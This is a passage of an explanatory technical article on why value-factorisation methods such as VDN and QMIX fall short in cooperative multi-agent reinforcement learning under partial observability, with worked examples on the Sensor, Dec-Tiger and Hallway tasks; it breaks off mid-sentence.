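# Why value factorisation fails in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observability and randomness

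## Teams that learn one shared value and act on local information

Value factorisation is a family of methods in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to earn a common reward. These methods train the whole team on one estimate of its future reward. They build that estimate from separate scores, one per agent, so that after training each agent can choose its actions using only its own score. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) started the current line of work by introducing value decomposition networks (VDN). *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) generalised the idea.

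Teams that learn this way can play badly together, even on small tasks, when each agent sees only part of its surroundings or when events are random. The agents may lack information they need, or the rule that combines their scores may be unable to express the payoffs. Learning may also settle on behaviour that works, but not well, or be distorted by noise. Telling these causes apart requires a precise description of the task and the training.

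### The task

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is a set of $n$ agents and $S$ is a set of environment states. At each step, all agents act simultaneously. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$, and these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is a single numerical reward shared by the whole team. Each agent then receives only its own observation $o_i$, drawn from its set $O_i$ with probabilities given by $O$. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

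*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes Box Pushing, a two-agent task that fits this definition. Two robots on a grid have to bring two small boxes and one large box to a target area. The large box gives the largest reward, but it moves only if both robots stand in parallel cells and push in the same step. The state contains the position of every robot and box. If each robot sees only the cell in front of it, however, robot 1 may observe only "empty cell" and have no information about where robot 2 is.

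Robot 1 does have its own past observations and actions. For agent $i$, the sequence of these so far is the local history $h_i$, and the joint history $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ collects the local histories of all agents. A policy for agent $i$ maps $h_i$ to an action. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the full history. For example, if a robot found the large box and then turned away, only its history contains the box's location.

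Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so no team needs to randomise. But that policy is hard to find because the number of joint policies grows so quickly with the number of steps. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 7 observation histories, which allows $2^7 = 128$ local policies and 16,384 joint ones. Over five steps there are more than four quintillion joint policies. In the worst case, the computation needed to find an exact solution grows doubly exponentially, so practical methods are designed to learn a good policy that may not be optimal.

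A team's expected return can be judged against two optima. The decentralised optimum is the best expected return of any team whose members act on local histories without messages. The shared-information optimum is the best they could achieve if they also saw one another's observations at every step, so it is at least as high. For example, two robots that pool their views can both head for the large box as soon as either finds it. Without pooling, they might have to search separately or follow a route fixed during training. A team can therefore reach the decentralised optimum and still fall well short of the shared-information optimum.

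### Why neither one big table nor separate learners will do

VDN and QMIX both extend Q-learning, a method for a single agent. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(h,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts well from then on. After each step, with reward $r$ and new history $h'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\big]$$

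The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and one that uses slightly more information because it includes a real reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$, but occasionally chooses at random to explore.

A team could in principle run this update on joint histories and joint actions, as if it were a single agent. But ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, nearly ten million, for every joint history, and the number of joint histories also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even a perfect table of values would not let the agents act separately, because looking up the best joint action requires every agent's history. Sunehag and colleagues also found that centralised learners failed on fairly simple two-player tasks, in a pattern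 they named the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has a useful policy, the other's exploration mostly disrupts it and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little. They give the example of a football team in which the weaker striker stops shooting.

The obvious alternative is to give every agent its own Q-learner, which learns from that agent's history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are also learning. While robot 2 still wanders at random, pushing the large box earns robot 1 almost nothing, so robot 1 lowers its estimate of the value of pushing. When robot 2 has learned to stand alongside, that estimate still reflects its earlier random behaviour. Amato notes that an independent learner's values average over whatever the other agents did during training. Sunehag and colleagues cite an older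 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which independent Q-learners could not distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment and failed on a stateless game with two agents and three actions each. Rashid and colleagues add that independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee even with unlimited exploration, though they acknowledge that it is a surprisingly strong benchmark in practice.

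Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) combines elements of each approach. Training usually happens in a simulator, where an algorithm can use all the agents' histories and even the true state. After training, each agent acts on its own local history. According to Amato, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He interprets it broadly, as covering any information or coordination that is available during learning but not afterwards.

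### From separate scores to one value

Factorisation is a form of CTDE in which the joint value function, $Q_{tot}$, has one component per agent. Each agent has a recurrent neural network that takes the agent's current observation and, in QMIX, its last action. The network carries an internal vector from step to step, and this vector represents the local history. For each available action, the network outputs one number, the utility $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$. The factorisation is a full decomposition if every utility depends only on one agent's local history and action, as in the standard forms of VDN and QMIX.

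VDN combines the utilities by adding them:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

No agent has a reward of its own. The team reward provides a target for the sum of the agents' $Q_i$, and gradient descent distributes the correction over the terms. Adding 5 to all of one agent's scores and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves every sum unchanged, so a single $Q_i$ need not predict any return. $Q_i$ is therefore a utility rather than a value in the strict sense.

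Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with a case in which the reward itself splits in two, $r = r_1(o_1,a_1) + r_2(o_2,a_2)$. The expected return then splits exactly into $\bar{Q}_1(s,\mathbf{a}) + \bar{Q}_2(s,\mathbf{a})$. But each part still depends on the full state and on both agents' actions, since what robot 2 does now can alter what robot 1 encounters later. VDN approximates $\bar{Q}_1(s,\mathbf{a})$ with $Q_1(h_1,a_1)$. Sunehag and colleagues expect this approximation to hold if an agent's history, or a message from its teammate, carries enough information. VDN therefore relies on two assumptions, additivity and locality, which can fail separately.

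QMIX relaxes additivity and keeps locality. In place of the sum it puts a mixing network, a function $f_s$ whose shape depends on the true state $s$:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},s) = f_s\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The inequality is the monotonicity condition: if one agent's utility goes up, the joint value must not go down. With $\mathbf{q}$ for the list of utilities, the mixer with one hidden layer is

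$$Q_{tot} = w_2(s)^{\top}\,\mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + b_1(s)\big) + b_2(s)$$

ELU, the exponential linear unit, is a standard activation function that increases everywhere. Small auxiliary networks, called hypernetworks, map the state to the weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. The networks that produce the weights take the absolute value of their outputs, so the weights are nonnegative, while the biases can have any sign. By the chain rule, the derivative of $Q_{tot}$ with respect to $Q_i$ is a sum of products of an entry of $w_2$, a slope of the ELU and an entry of $W_1$. None of these factors is negative, so $Q_{tot}$ is monotonic in each $Q_i$.

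The state enters through the weights so that $Q_{tot}$ can rise or fall with the state in any way, which it could not do if the state passed through the monotonic layers as an ordinary input. The longer account by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the network uses ELU instead of the more common ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. With nonnegative weights, negative utilities would tend to stay negative, and the gradient to all the agents would vanish.

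The gain over a plain sum shows up in a two-step game from the 2018 paper. In the first step agent 1 chooses between two payoff tables. In one table every joint action pays 7. In the other the payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 8. The team explored completely at random for 5,000 episodes, which left the form of $Q_{tot}$ as the only obstacle. VDN learned these values for the second table:

| Joint action | True payoff | Value learned by VDN |
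|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 |

The errors are what arithmetic predicts, since the closest sum of two separate scores to 0, 1, 1, 8, in the least-squares sense, is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6.5. VDN still picks the right joint action within this table, but one step earlier it compares about 6.5 with a reliable 7 and chooses the wrong table. An error that does no harm at one step can therefore cause a wrong choice at the step before. Rashid and colleagues report that QMIX represented the payoffs accurately and earned 8. QMIX also has limits, mainly with payoffs in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

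### Why separate choices add up to the best joint choice

For agents to act apart, their individual choices must agree with the joint estimate. Son and colleagues, in their 2019 work on a later method, QTRAN, named this requirement the Individual-Global-Max condition, or IGM. It holds at a joint history $\mathbf{h}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

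Monotonicity is enough to guarantee it, and the proof is short. Let $a_i^*$ be the action with the highest utility for agent $i$, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be any joint action whatever. Swap agent 1's action for $a_1^*$. Its utility rises or stays the same and the other inputs do not move, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. Now swap agent 2's action for $a_2^*$, and carry on through the team:

$$f_s\big(Q_1(a_1),Q_2(a_2),\dots\big) \le f_s\big(Q_1(a_1^*),Q_2(a_2),\dots\big) \le \dots \le f_s\big(Q_1(a_1^*),\dots,Q_n(a_n^*)\big)$$

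(The line omits the histories for readability.) Since $\mathbf{a}$ was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher value than $\mathbf{a}^*$. A sum is monotonic, so VDN satisfies IGM too.

If the mixer gives an agent weight zero in some state, that agent's choice has no effect on $Q_{tot}$ there, and several joint actions tie for the maximum. The joint action formed by the agents' own choices is still one of them. The converse of the theorem is false because some functions satisfy IGM without being monotonic. QTRAN and QPLEX are attempts to represent these functions too.

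IGM requires the agents' choices to match the learned estimate $Q_{tot}$, which may be wrong. If $Q_{tot}$ ranks the joint actions incorrectly, the agents will satisfy IGM and still carry out a bad joint action. The proof also shows that $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the same for every state $s$, because the state can change how much an agent's utility counts but not how that utility ranks the agent's actions.

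### One transition through training

QMIX learns by shrinking the squared temporal-difference error over a batch of $B$ stored steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(y_b - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_b,\mathbf{a}_b,s_b;\theta)\big)^2, \qquad y_b = r_b + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}'_b,\mathbf{a}',s'_b;\theta^-)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights in the agent networks and hypernetworks, and $\theta^-$ denotes an older copy of them. The algorithm refreshes this copy only occasionally, so that the target $y$ does not shift with every update. VDN uses the same loss with the sum in place of the mixer.

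Suppose both robots stand beside the large box. The numbers are invented, and the mixer has a single linear layer to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Robot 1 scores "push" at 1.2 and "wait" at 0.4. Robot 2 scores "push" at 0.5 and "wait" at 0.9, so its greedy choice is to wait, but on this step it explores at random and pushes. The box moves and the team receives a reward of 1. The algorithm stores the state, both actions, the reward, both new observations and the next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past episodes.

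Later the algorithm draws that episode from the buffer. It runs both recurrent networks from the first step to the push, which rebuilds their internal vectors. For the state at the push, the hypernetworks produce weights of 0.5 and 2 and a bias of 0.1, so the predicted joint value is $0.5 \times 1.2 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.7$.

The target is computed from the best joint value at the next step. Under IGM, this value can be found from each robot's highest utility, without searching the joint actions. If those utilities are 1.0 and 2.0, the older copy of the mixer combines them into 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$, and the error is 2.0. For ten agents with five actions each, this method checks 50 utilities, while a full search would check nearly ten million joint actions.

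Gradient descent now raises the utility of "push" for both robots. The derivative of the squared error is −2 for robot 1's utility and −8 for robot 2's, because the error passes back through weights of 0.5 and 2. With the same prediction and target, both derivatives would have been −4 in VDN. Neither method measures what each robot contributed. VDN gives every robot the same correction, while QMIX scales each correction by the mixer's weights, which are learned in the same update. After enough such steps, robot 2's utility for "push" may exceed its utility for "wait", and it will then push without random exploration.

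### What remains at execution

After training, the agents no longer use the mixing network, the hypernetworks, the replay buffer or the older copy of the weights, and they no longer receive the state or the reward signal. Each agent keeps its recurrent network, feeds it each local observation in turn, and takes the action with the highest utility.

The internal vector is then the agent's whole memory. A local history includes the first observation, so if that observation reveals where the agent started, a recurrent agent can in principle remember it. The agent can also in principle count, because the length of the history is the number of steps taken. Two robots that both count could push together on the tenth step without communicating. Training may not find such a solution, and some implementations make it harder to find. Amato notes that it is common to train recurrent networks on fixed-length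 pieces of history, of ten steps for example, and a piece from the middle of an episode does not contain its start.

VDN and QMIX are old for machine learning methods, but they are still common baselines for new ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the algorithms for their 2025 comparison partly because they were widely used as competitive baselines, and list earlier evaluations of QMIX on five families of benchmarks. They also found that many newer algorithms with leading results on StarCraft and football tasks may do worse than standard methods on fully cooperative tasks. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used both VDN and QMIX as baselines, *Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluated both, and *SACHI* (2026) built its method on QMIX. *MARL-BattleGrounds*, a benchmark from October 2026, includes QMIX and a VDN variant among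 its reference baselines.

A richer mixer does not always perform better. According to Amato, VDN is a popular baseline because its simple sum often does poorly next to more sophisticated methods. But *Certifying cooperation* (2026) compared five algorithms on five types of task in which agents have to reach an exit, and VDN came first and QMIX last on every type. QMIX ran out of time in 68% of its episodes.

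## Missing information and the limit it sets on every mixing network

Up to 2019, researchers improved value factorisation mainly by widening the range of joint values that a mixer could express, from VDN's sum to QMIX and then QTRAN. In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that for many tasks with partial observability and random events, mixing networks do not suffice for coordinated action, "regardless of how powerful" they are. They reasoned that full decomposition removes every dependency between the agents' utilities, which leaves each agent uncertain about its teammates' states and actions. They expected this uncertainty to grow during an episode and to make performance "arbitrarily worse". Their method, NDQ, adds short messages between agents during execution.

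The claim covers two different shortfalls. A team whose agents cannot exchange messages may do worse than a team that pools its observations, and no mixing network can change that. It may also do worse than the best possible team without messages, and missing information cannot explain that gap. The first shortfall follows from a short proof. The second needs evidence from each task, and the paper's simplest example provides none.

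### What a mixer can and cannot change

Take any team trained with full decomposition, whatever its mixer and however well the training went. In use, agent $i$ follows the policy

$$\pi_i(h_i) = \arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

with some fixed rule for ties. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on another agent's history. The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ is therefore one of the policies that act on local histories without messages, and the decentralised optimum is by definition the highest return among these:

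$$V(\pi) \le \max_{\pi'_1,\dots,\pi'_n} V(\pi'_1,\dots,\pi'_n) = V_{\text{dec}}$$

The mixer affects which utilities the agents learn, but it gives them no information when they act. This limit does not depend on monotonicity or IGM, so it applies to QTRAN, QPLEX and any other mixer.

Letting agents randomise their actions does not raise the limit. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove this by treating a team of randomising agents as a probability distribution over deterministic joint policies. The team's expected return is then a weighted average of those policies' expected returns, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The same reasoning applies if the agents agree on a shared random number before the episode starts.

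Even VDN, the simplest mixer, can in principle reach the limit set by missing information. Let $\pi^*$ be the best decentralised joint policy, and set $Q_i(h_i,a_i) = 1$ if $a_i = \pi^*_i(h_i)$ and 0 otherwise. VDN's sum of these utilities is highest exactly when every agent follows $\pi^*$. The limit is therefore the same for VDN, QMIX and richer mixers, and all of them can reach it with suitable utilities. But the utilities above predict reward poorly, and training that minimises the temporal-difference error may never find them or others that rank the actions equally well. A better mixer can help only with this training problem.

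"Arbitrarily worse" is accurate if the team is compared with one that pools its observations. Suppose agent 1 watches $t$ fair coin tosses, agent 2 sees none of them, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 then names the whole sequence. With shared observations, the team can always earn 1. Without them, its expected reward is $2^{-t}$ whatever agent 2 guesses, and this shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. A QMIX team that earned $2^{-t}$ would therefore be doing as well as any team can without sharing observations.

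### The Sensor task

Wang and colleagues illustrate their claim with a small task, Sensor, in which three agents each control one sensor in a chain. Area 1 lies between sensors 1 and 2, and area 2 lies between sensors 2 and 3. To locate a target, two sensors must scan its area in the same step. Target 1 appears in area 1 at every step, and locating it earns the team a reward of 20. Target 2 appears in area 2 with probability 0.5, and locating it earns 30. Each agent observes whether there is a target in the areas next to it, then scans in one of four directions or does nothing. Each scan reduces the team's reward by 5.

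Sensor 2 can help with only one target at a time. If target 2 is present, the best joint action is for sensors 2 and 3 to scan area 2 while sensor 1 stays off, which nets $30 - 10 = 20$. If target 2 is absent, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1 while sensor 3 stays off, which nets $20 - 10 = 10$. Wang and colleagues describe this policy but do not derive the two optima. The calculation below uses their rules but is not theirs, and it assumes that target 2's presence is drawn independently at each step.

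Sensors 2 and 3 both observe target 2, so they can always respond to it. The table gives the team's net reward per step for each of sensor 1's options, with sensors 2 and 3 making their best response.

| Sensor 1 | Target 2 present | Target 2 absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scans area 1 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12.5 |
| Always off | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Off if target 2 is present, otherwise scans | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 15 |

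The last row is the shared-information optimum, 15 per step. Sensor 1 cannot follow that rule by itself because it cannot see area 2. Its history doesn't help either, because it observes target 1 at every step, and earlier appearances of target 2 would not predict the next one even if sensor 1 had seen them. That leaves the first two rows and mixtures of them. For example, if sensor 1 scans on alternate steps, the other two can keep count of the steps and adapt, but the average is halfway between 12.5 and 10. The decentralised optimum is therefore 12.5 per step.

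Wang and colleagues report that QMIX converged to a team reward of 12.5 per step. They call the learned policy sub-optimal and explain that the mixing network cannot give sensor 1 information about whether target 2 is present. The explanation is correct, but no team can earn more than 12.5 without messages. Only one policy earns that much without them. In that policy, sensor 1 always scans, and sensor 2 turns to area 2 whenever target 2 appears. QMIX must therefore have learned the best policy possible without messages, so its result on this task is not a failure of learning.

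One bit per step closes the gap. If sensor 3 tells sensor 1 whether target 2 is present, sensor 1 can save a useless scan half the time, which is worth $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. Sensor 2 could send the same bit. NDQ learned to do this when its penalty on message content was set to $10^{-3}$: agent 3 informed agent 1, and the method could drop the messages between all other pairs. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, agent 2 sent a redundant message to agent 1 as well. With a penalty of 1, no message survived. (A "bit" in the paper is one real-valued component of a message, although a yes or no is all that sensor 1 needs.)

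The value of the bit depends on how uncertain sensor 1 is. Suppose target 2 appears with probability $p$ instead of 0.5. By the same calculation, the difference between the two optima is

$$\Delta(p) = \begin{cases} 5p & \text{if } p \le 2/3 \\ 10(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 2/3 \end{cases}$$

When target 2 appears with probability $p$ below $2/3$, sensor 1 does best to scan every time, which wastes 5 whenever the target appears. Above $2/3$, sensor 1 does best to stay off, and the team forgoes a net 10 whenever the target is absent. The average loss peaks at $p = 2/3$, at about 3.3 per step. It is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, because the target is then always absent or always present, and seeing area 2 would give sensor 1 no new information.

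The same ambiguity affects the larger experiments in the paper. Wang and colleagues took NDQ's advantage over QMIX on several StarCraft combat maps as evidence that full factorisation often causes miscoordination. On one of these maps, an allied scout, the Overseer, starts next to four enemy units at a random place. Two allied fighters start at another random place and have to find the enemy, which only the Overseer can see at first. Messages give a team an advantage here however well either method learns. To tell how much of QMIX's deficit comes from missing information and how much from poor learning, we would need an estimate of how well the best possible team could do without messages. The paper's Hallway task is a better test of learning, because its agents could coordinate without messages by learning a fixed arrival time.

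### Lossy decomposition

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of missing information through the joint value. They start from a joint value $Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})$ that depends on the true state and ask whether utilities based on local information can reproduce its best joint action. They give two definitions, stated here with the local history $h_i$ as the local information:

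- A local history is an *insufficient observation* of the state if the state can change while the history stays the same.
- The decomposition of $Q_{tot}$ into utilities is *lossy* if there is some state $s$, with accompanying local histories, for which

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) \ne \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

Their Proposition 1 states that if a local history is insufficient, there exists a joint value whose decomposition is lossy. To prove it, suppose agent $i$ has the same history $h_i$ in two states, $s$ and $s'$. Choose a $Q_{tot}$ with a single best joint action in each state, such that agent $i$'s part of it is $x$ in $s$ and $y$ in $s'$, with $x \ne y$. The utilities $Q_i(h_i,\cdot)$ depend only on the history, so they are the same in both states. If $x$ has the highest utility, the agent's choice is wrong in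 $s'$, and if $y$ has the highest, it is wrong in $s$. Any third action is wrong in both. A tie between $x$ and $y$ fails to single out the correct action in either state, so no choice of utilities avoids the loss.

Hong and colleagues prove this slightly differently, by assuming that every agent's local information is the same in both states. They infer that a lossless decomposition would require the same best joint action in both states, and dismiss this as "impossible in practical applications". The proof above requires only one agent to have the same information in both states, as in Sensor, where sensors 2 and 3 observe everything that matters but sensor 1 does not.

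It also avoids the remark about practical applications, which is too strong because parts of the state often change without affecting what anyone should do. Suppose target 2 were worth 15 instead of 30. Locating it would net 5, while target 1 nets 10, so sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1 whether target 2 is there or not. Sensor 1's history is still insufficient, but nothing is lost. The proposition guarantees that some joint value cannot be decomposed without loss, but whether this is true of a particular task's joint value depends on the rewards.

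Lossiness also does not measure how much reward a team loses. In the original Sensor task with $p = 0.01$, the decomposition is still lossy, but the team loses only 0.05 per step out of 10.1. Under the definition, one mismatch in a state that hardly ever occurs counts as much as a mismatch at every step.

Lossy decomposition affects every method with decentralised execution, including independent learners, although Hong and colleagues present it as a defect of IGM. The proof relies only on each agent choosing from its own history. The definition compares the team's actions with those of a team that sees the whole state, so even the best decentralised policy can be lossy. In Sensor, that policy has sensor 1 scan when a fully informed team would have it switched off. A lossy decomposition therefore does not show that a team has fallen short of the decentralised optimum.

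It also matters whether "local observation" means the latest observation or the whole history. Hong and colleagues use the phrase for what they formally define as an action-observation history. If the latest observation is insufficient but the history is enough, as for the robot that turned away from the large box, memory can supply the missing information without any messages.

Their StarCraft results show that causes other than missing information can contribute a lot to failure. They set the agents' sight range to zero, so each agent received only its own attributes and available actions. QMIX still won 98.3% of games on the map 8m, but only 1.9% on 3s_vs_5z. A variant of QMIX trained partly by imitation won 43.9% on 3s_vs_5z. Its agents had the same information during play, so the same limit on performance applied to them. Most of the gap between QMIX and the variant on this map could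 therefore have been closed without the agents exchanging messages.

### Values that assume a better-informed team

Missing information can also distort the estimates that a team uses to choose its actions. In *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic*, Mandersloot (2020) explains that when agents share all their observations, one can treat the team as a single "puppeteer" who chooses every agent's action. Without this sharing, an agent cannot calculate the probability of each state as the puppeteer would, because the calculation requires every agent's actions and observations.

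Oliehoek and colleagues study three value functions that are easier to compute than $Q^*$, the value for the best decentralised team. Each one assumes that the team will be better informed than it really is:

- $Q_{MDP}$ assumes a puppeteer who sees the true state from the next step onwards.
- $Q_{POMDP}$ assumes a puppeteer who receives all the agents' observations at once but does not see the state itself.
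- $Q_{BG}$ assumes that the agents learn one another's observations one step late. The letters stand for Bayesian game, a game in which players have private information.

The highest value of $Q_{POMDP}$ at the start of an episode is the shared-information optimum. Oliehoek and colleagues cite a result by Pynadath and Tambe that sharing all observations is optimal when communication is instantaneous and carries no penalty, so no other messaging scheme can beat this optimum.

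The four functions have a fixed order:

$$Q^* \le Q_{BG} \le Q_{POMDP} \le Q_{MDP}$$

The first two inequalities hold because shortening the communication delay can never lower the best return. A team that receives information after $k$ steps can wait one more step before using it, and can therefore copy any policy of a team with a delay of $k+1$. A puppeteer with pooled observations has a delay of zero, while a decentralised team has a delay as long as the whole episode. The last inequality holds because the state is at least as informative about the future as any collection of observations.

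The equations show where the extra value comes from. Let $R(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ be the expected immediate reward, $\mathbf{o} = (o_1,\dots,o_n)$ the next joint observation and $\mathbf{h}'$ the joint history that includes it. Without discounting,

$$Q_{POMDP}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o}\mid\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{POMDP}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')$$

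$$Q_{BG}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) + \max_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n} \sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o}\mid\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,Q_{BG}\big(\mathbf{h}',\beta_1(o_1),\dots,\beta_n(o_n)\big)$$

In the first equation the maximum is inside the sum, so the puppeteer picks a separate joint action for every joint observation. In the second the maximum is outside the sum, so each agent must settle on one rule $\beta_i$ that maps its own observation to an action, and the rules have to work well on average over what the others might see.

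Oliehoek and colleagues give an example with two agents and four equally likely pairs of observations. The best joint actions for the four pairs are worth 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, so a central controller that sees both observations expects 3.1. When each agent must act on its own observation alone, the best pair of rules yields 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, an average of 2.75. In Sensor, $Q_{MDP}$ and $Q_{POMDP}$ both imply 15 per step, because the pooled observations reveal both targets. $Q_{BG}$ and $Q^*$ both imply 12.5, because knowing where target 2 was one step ago doesn't help.

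Such optimistic values can lead to bad decisions. In the Dec-Tiger problem, two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can open either door or listen. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random. Over four steps, the best decentralised team earns 4.80 on average. Each of its agents listens three times, then opens a door only if all three sounds it heard came from the same side.

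Oliehoek and colleagues also built policies step by step, using each of the three approximations in place of $Q^*$. They recovered the optimal policy with $Q_{POMDP}$ and $Q_{BG}$, but $Q_{MDP}$ gave a policy worth only 3.19, in which the agents open a door after two matching sounds. $Q_{MDP}$ is calculated as if the puppeteer will see the tiger's new position at the next step, so it does not account for the clues the team loses by opening a door. But a tighter bound does not always give a better policy. In a variant where the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8, $Q_{MDP}$ and $Q_{BG}$ led to the optimal four-step policy, while $Q_{POMDP}$ did not.

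Dec-Tiger is also an exception to the idea that agents become less certain about their teammates over time. While both agents listen, they gather evidence about the same tiger, so each can predict more and more reliably which door the other will favour.

Q-learning on a single table of joint histories and joint actions takes the maximum over joint actions given the joint history, as $Q_{POMDP}$ does. With enough data, the table would contain the values of a central controller that sees every agent's history. In Sensor, it would predict 15 per step for agents that can earn at most 12.5 when they act separately. Full decomposition with IGM avoids this error because the maximum in the training target falls on the actions that the agents would choose separately. If $Q_{tot}$ is accurate, it then gives the value of the team's actual behaviour.

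$Q_{POMDP}$ also undervalues some actions relative to others, such as those that help one agent infer what a teammate has observed. Oliehoek and colleagues note that this information is redundant in $Q_{POMDP}$, which assumes a central controller that already has both agents' observations. When agents act separately, such an action can be worth taking for the information alone.

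## The Hallway task

Sensor could not show whether QMIX learns well, because QMIX found the best policy available there without messages. On Hallway, another small task from the same paper, QMIX lost about half of its games. Wang and colleagues again attributed this to miscoordination caused by full decomposition. Yet two agents can win every game of Hallway without exchanging a message, so missing information cannot explain the losses, which occurred because the team failed to learn a common rule about when to arrive.

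### The rules and the first results

Each of the two agents has its own corridor, with cells $a_1$ to $a_m$ for agent A and $b_1$ to $b_n$ for agent B. A shared goal, $g$, lies just to the left of both $a_1$ and $b_1$. An episode begins with each agent on a random cell of its corridor. At every step, an agent sees its own position but not its teammate's, and it can move left, move right or stay still. If both agents reach $g$ in the same step, the team earns 10. If one gets there first, the episode ends and the team earns nothing. The episode also ends after $\max(m,n)+10$ steps. The starting positions are the only source of randomness in these rules.

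Wang and colleagues gave each corridor four cells, which sets the limit at 14 steps. QMIX lost about half the games. NDQ, which adds messages to a mixer like QMIX's, won every game, even with 80% of the message bits dropped.

One episode in the paper shows how NDQ's agents used their messages. A started on $a_4$ and B on $b_3$. Both moved left for two steps without sending messages, which brought B to $b_1$. B then stopped and kept sending A a single message component with the value 5.24, until A reached $a_1$ and sent its own signal. They then stepped left together and won.

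### A timetable that needs no messages

The paper does not calculate how well a team could do without messages. The calculations below use its rules, with four cells in each corridor, but do not come from the paper.

If both agents move left at every step, an agent that starts on cell $i$ reaches the goal at step $i$. The team then wins only when both agents start equally far from the goal, which happens in 4 of the 16 combinations of starting cells, or 25% of games.

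A timetable does much better. Suppose both agents aim to arrive at step 4, the earliest step that they can reach from every start. After $t$ steps, an agent on cell $i$ follows the rule

$$\text{move left if } i = 4-t, \qquad \text{stay if } i < 4-t.$$

An agent that starts on cell 4 moves immediately, and one that starts on cell 1 waits three steps. Both agents always arrive at step 4, so the team wins every game.

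Under the timetable, as in Dec-Tiger, the agents become more certain about each other as the episode goes on. At the start, A knows only that B is on one of four cells. After one step B can be on only three of them, after two steps on two, and after three steps it must be on $b_1$. A can work this out without a message because both agents follow the same rule.

The timetable requires each agent to know how many steps have passed. Wang and colleagues list only the agent's position as an observation, and they use the default QMIX network from PyMARL, a software framework for multi-agent learning. Later papers describe much the same inputs. In *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each agent observes only its own position. In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the agents' recurrent networks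 take the current observation and the previous action. None of these papers mentions a clock, so an agent has to keep count in its recurrent network's memory.

With four cells, an agent does not even have to count. It can always arrive at step 4 if it knows its position and its previous action:

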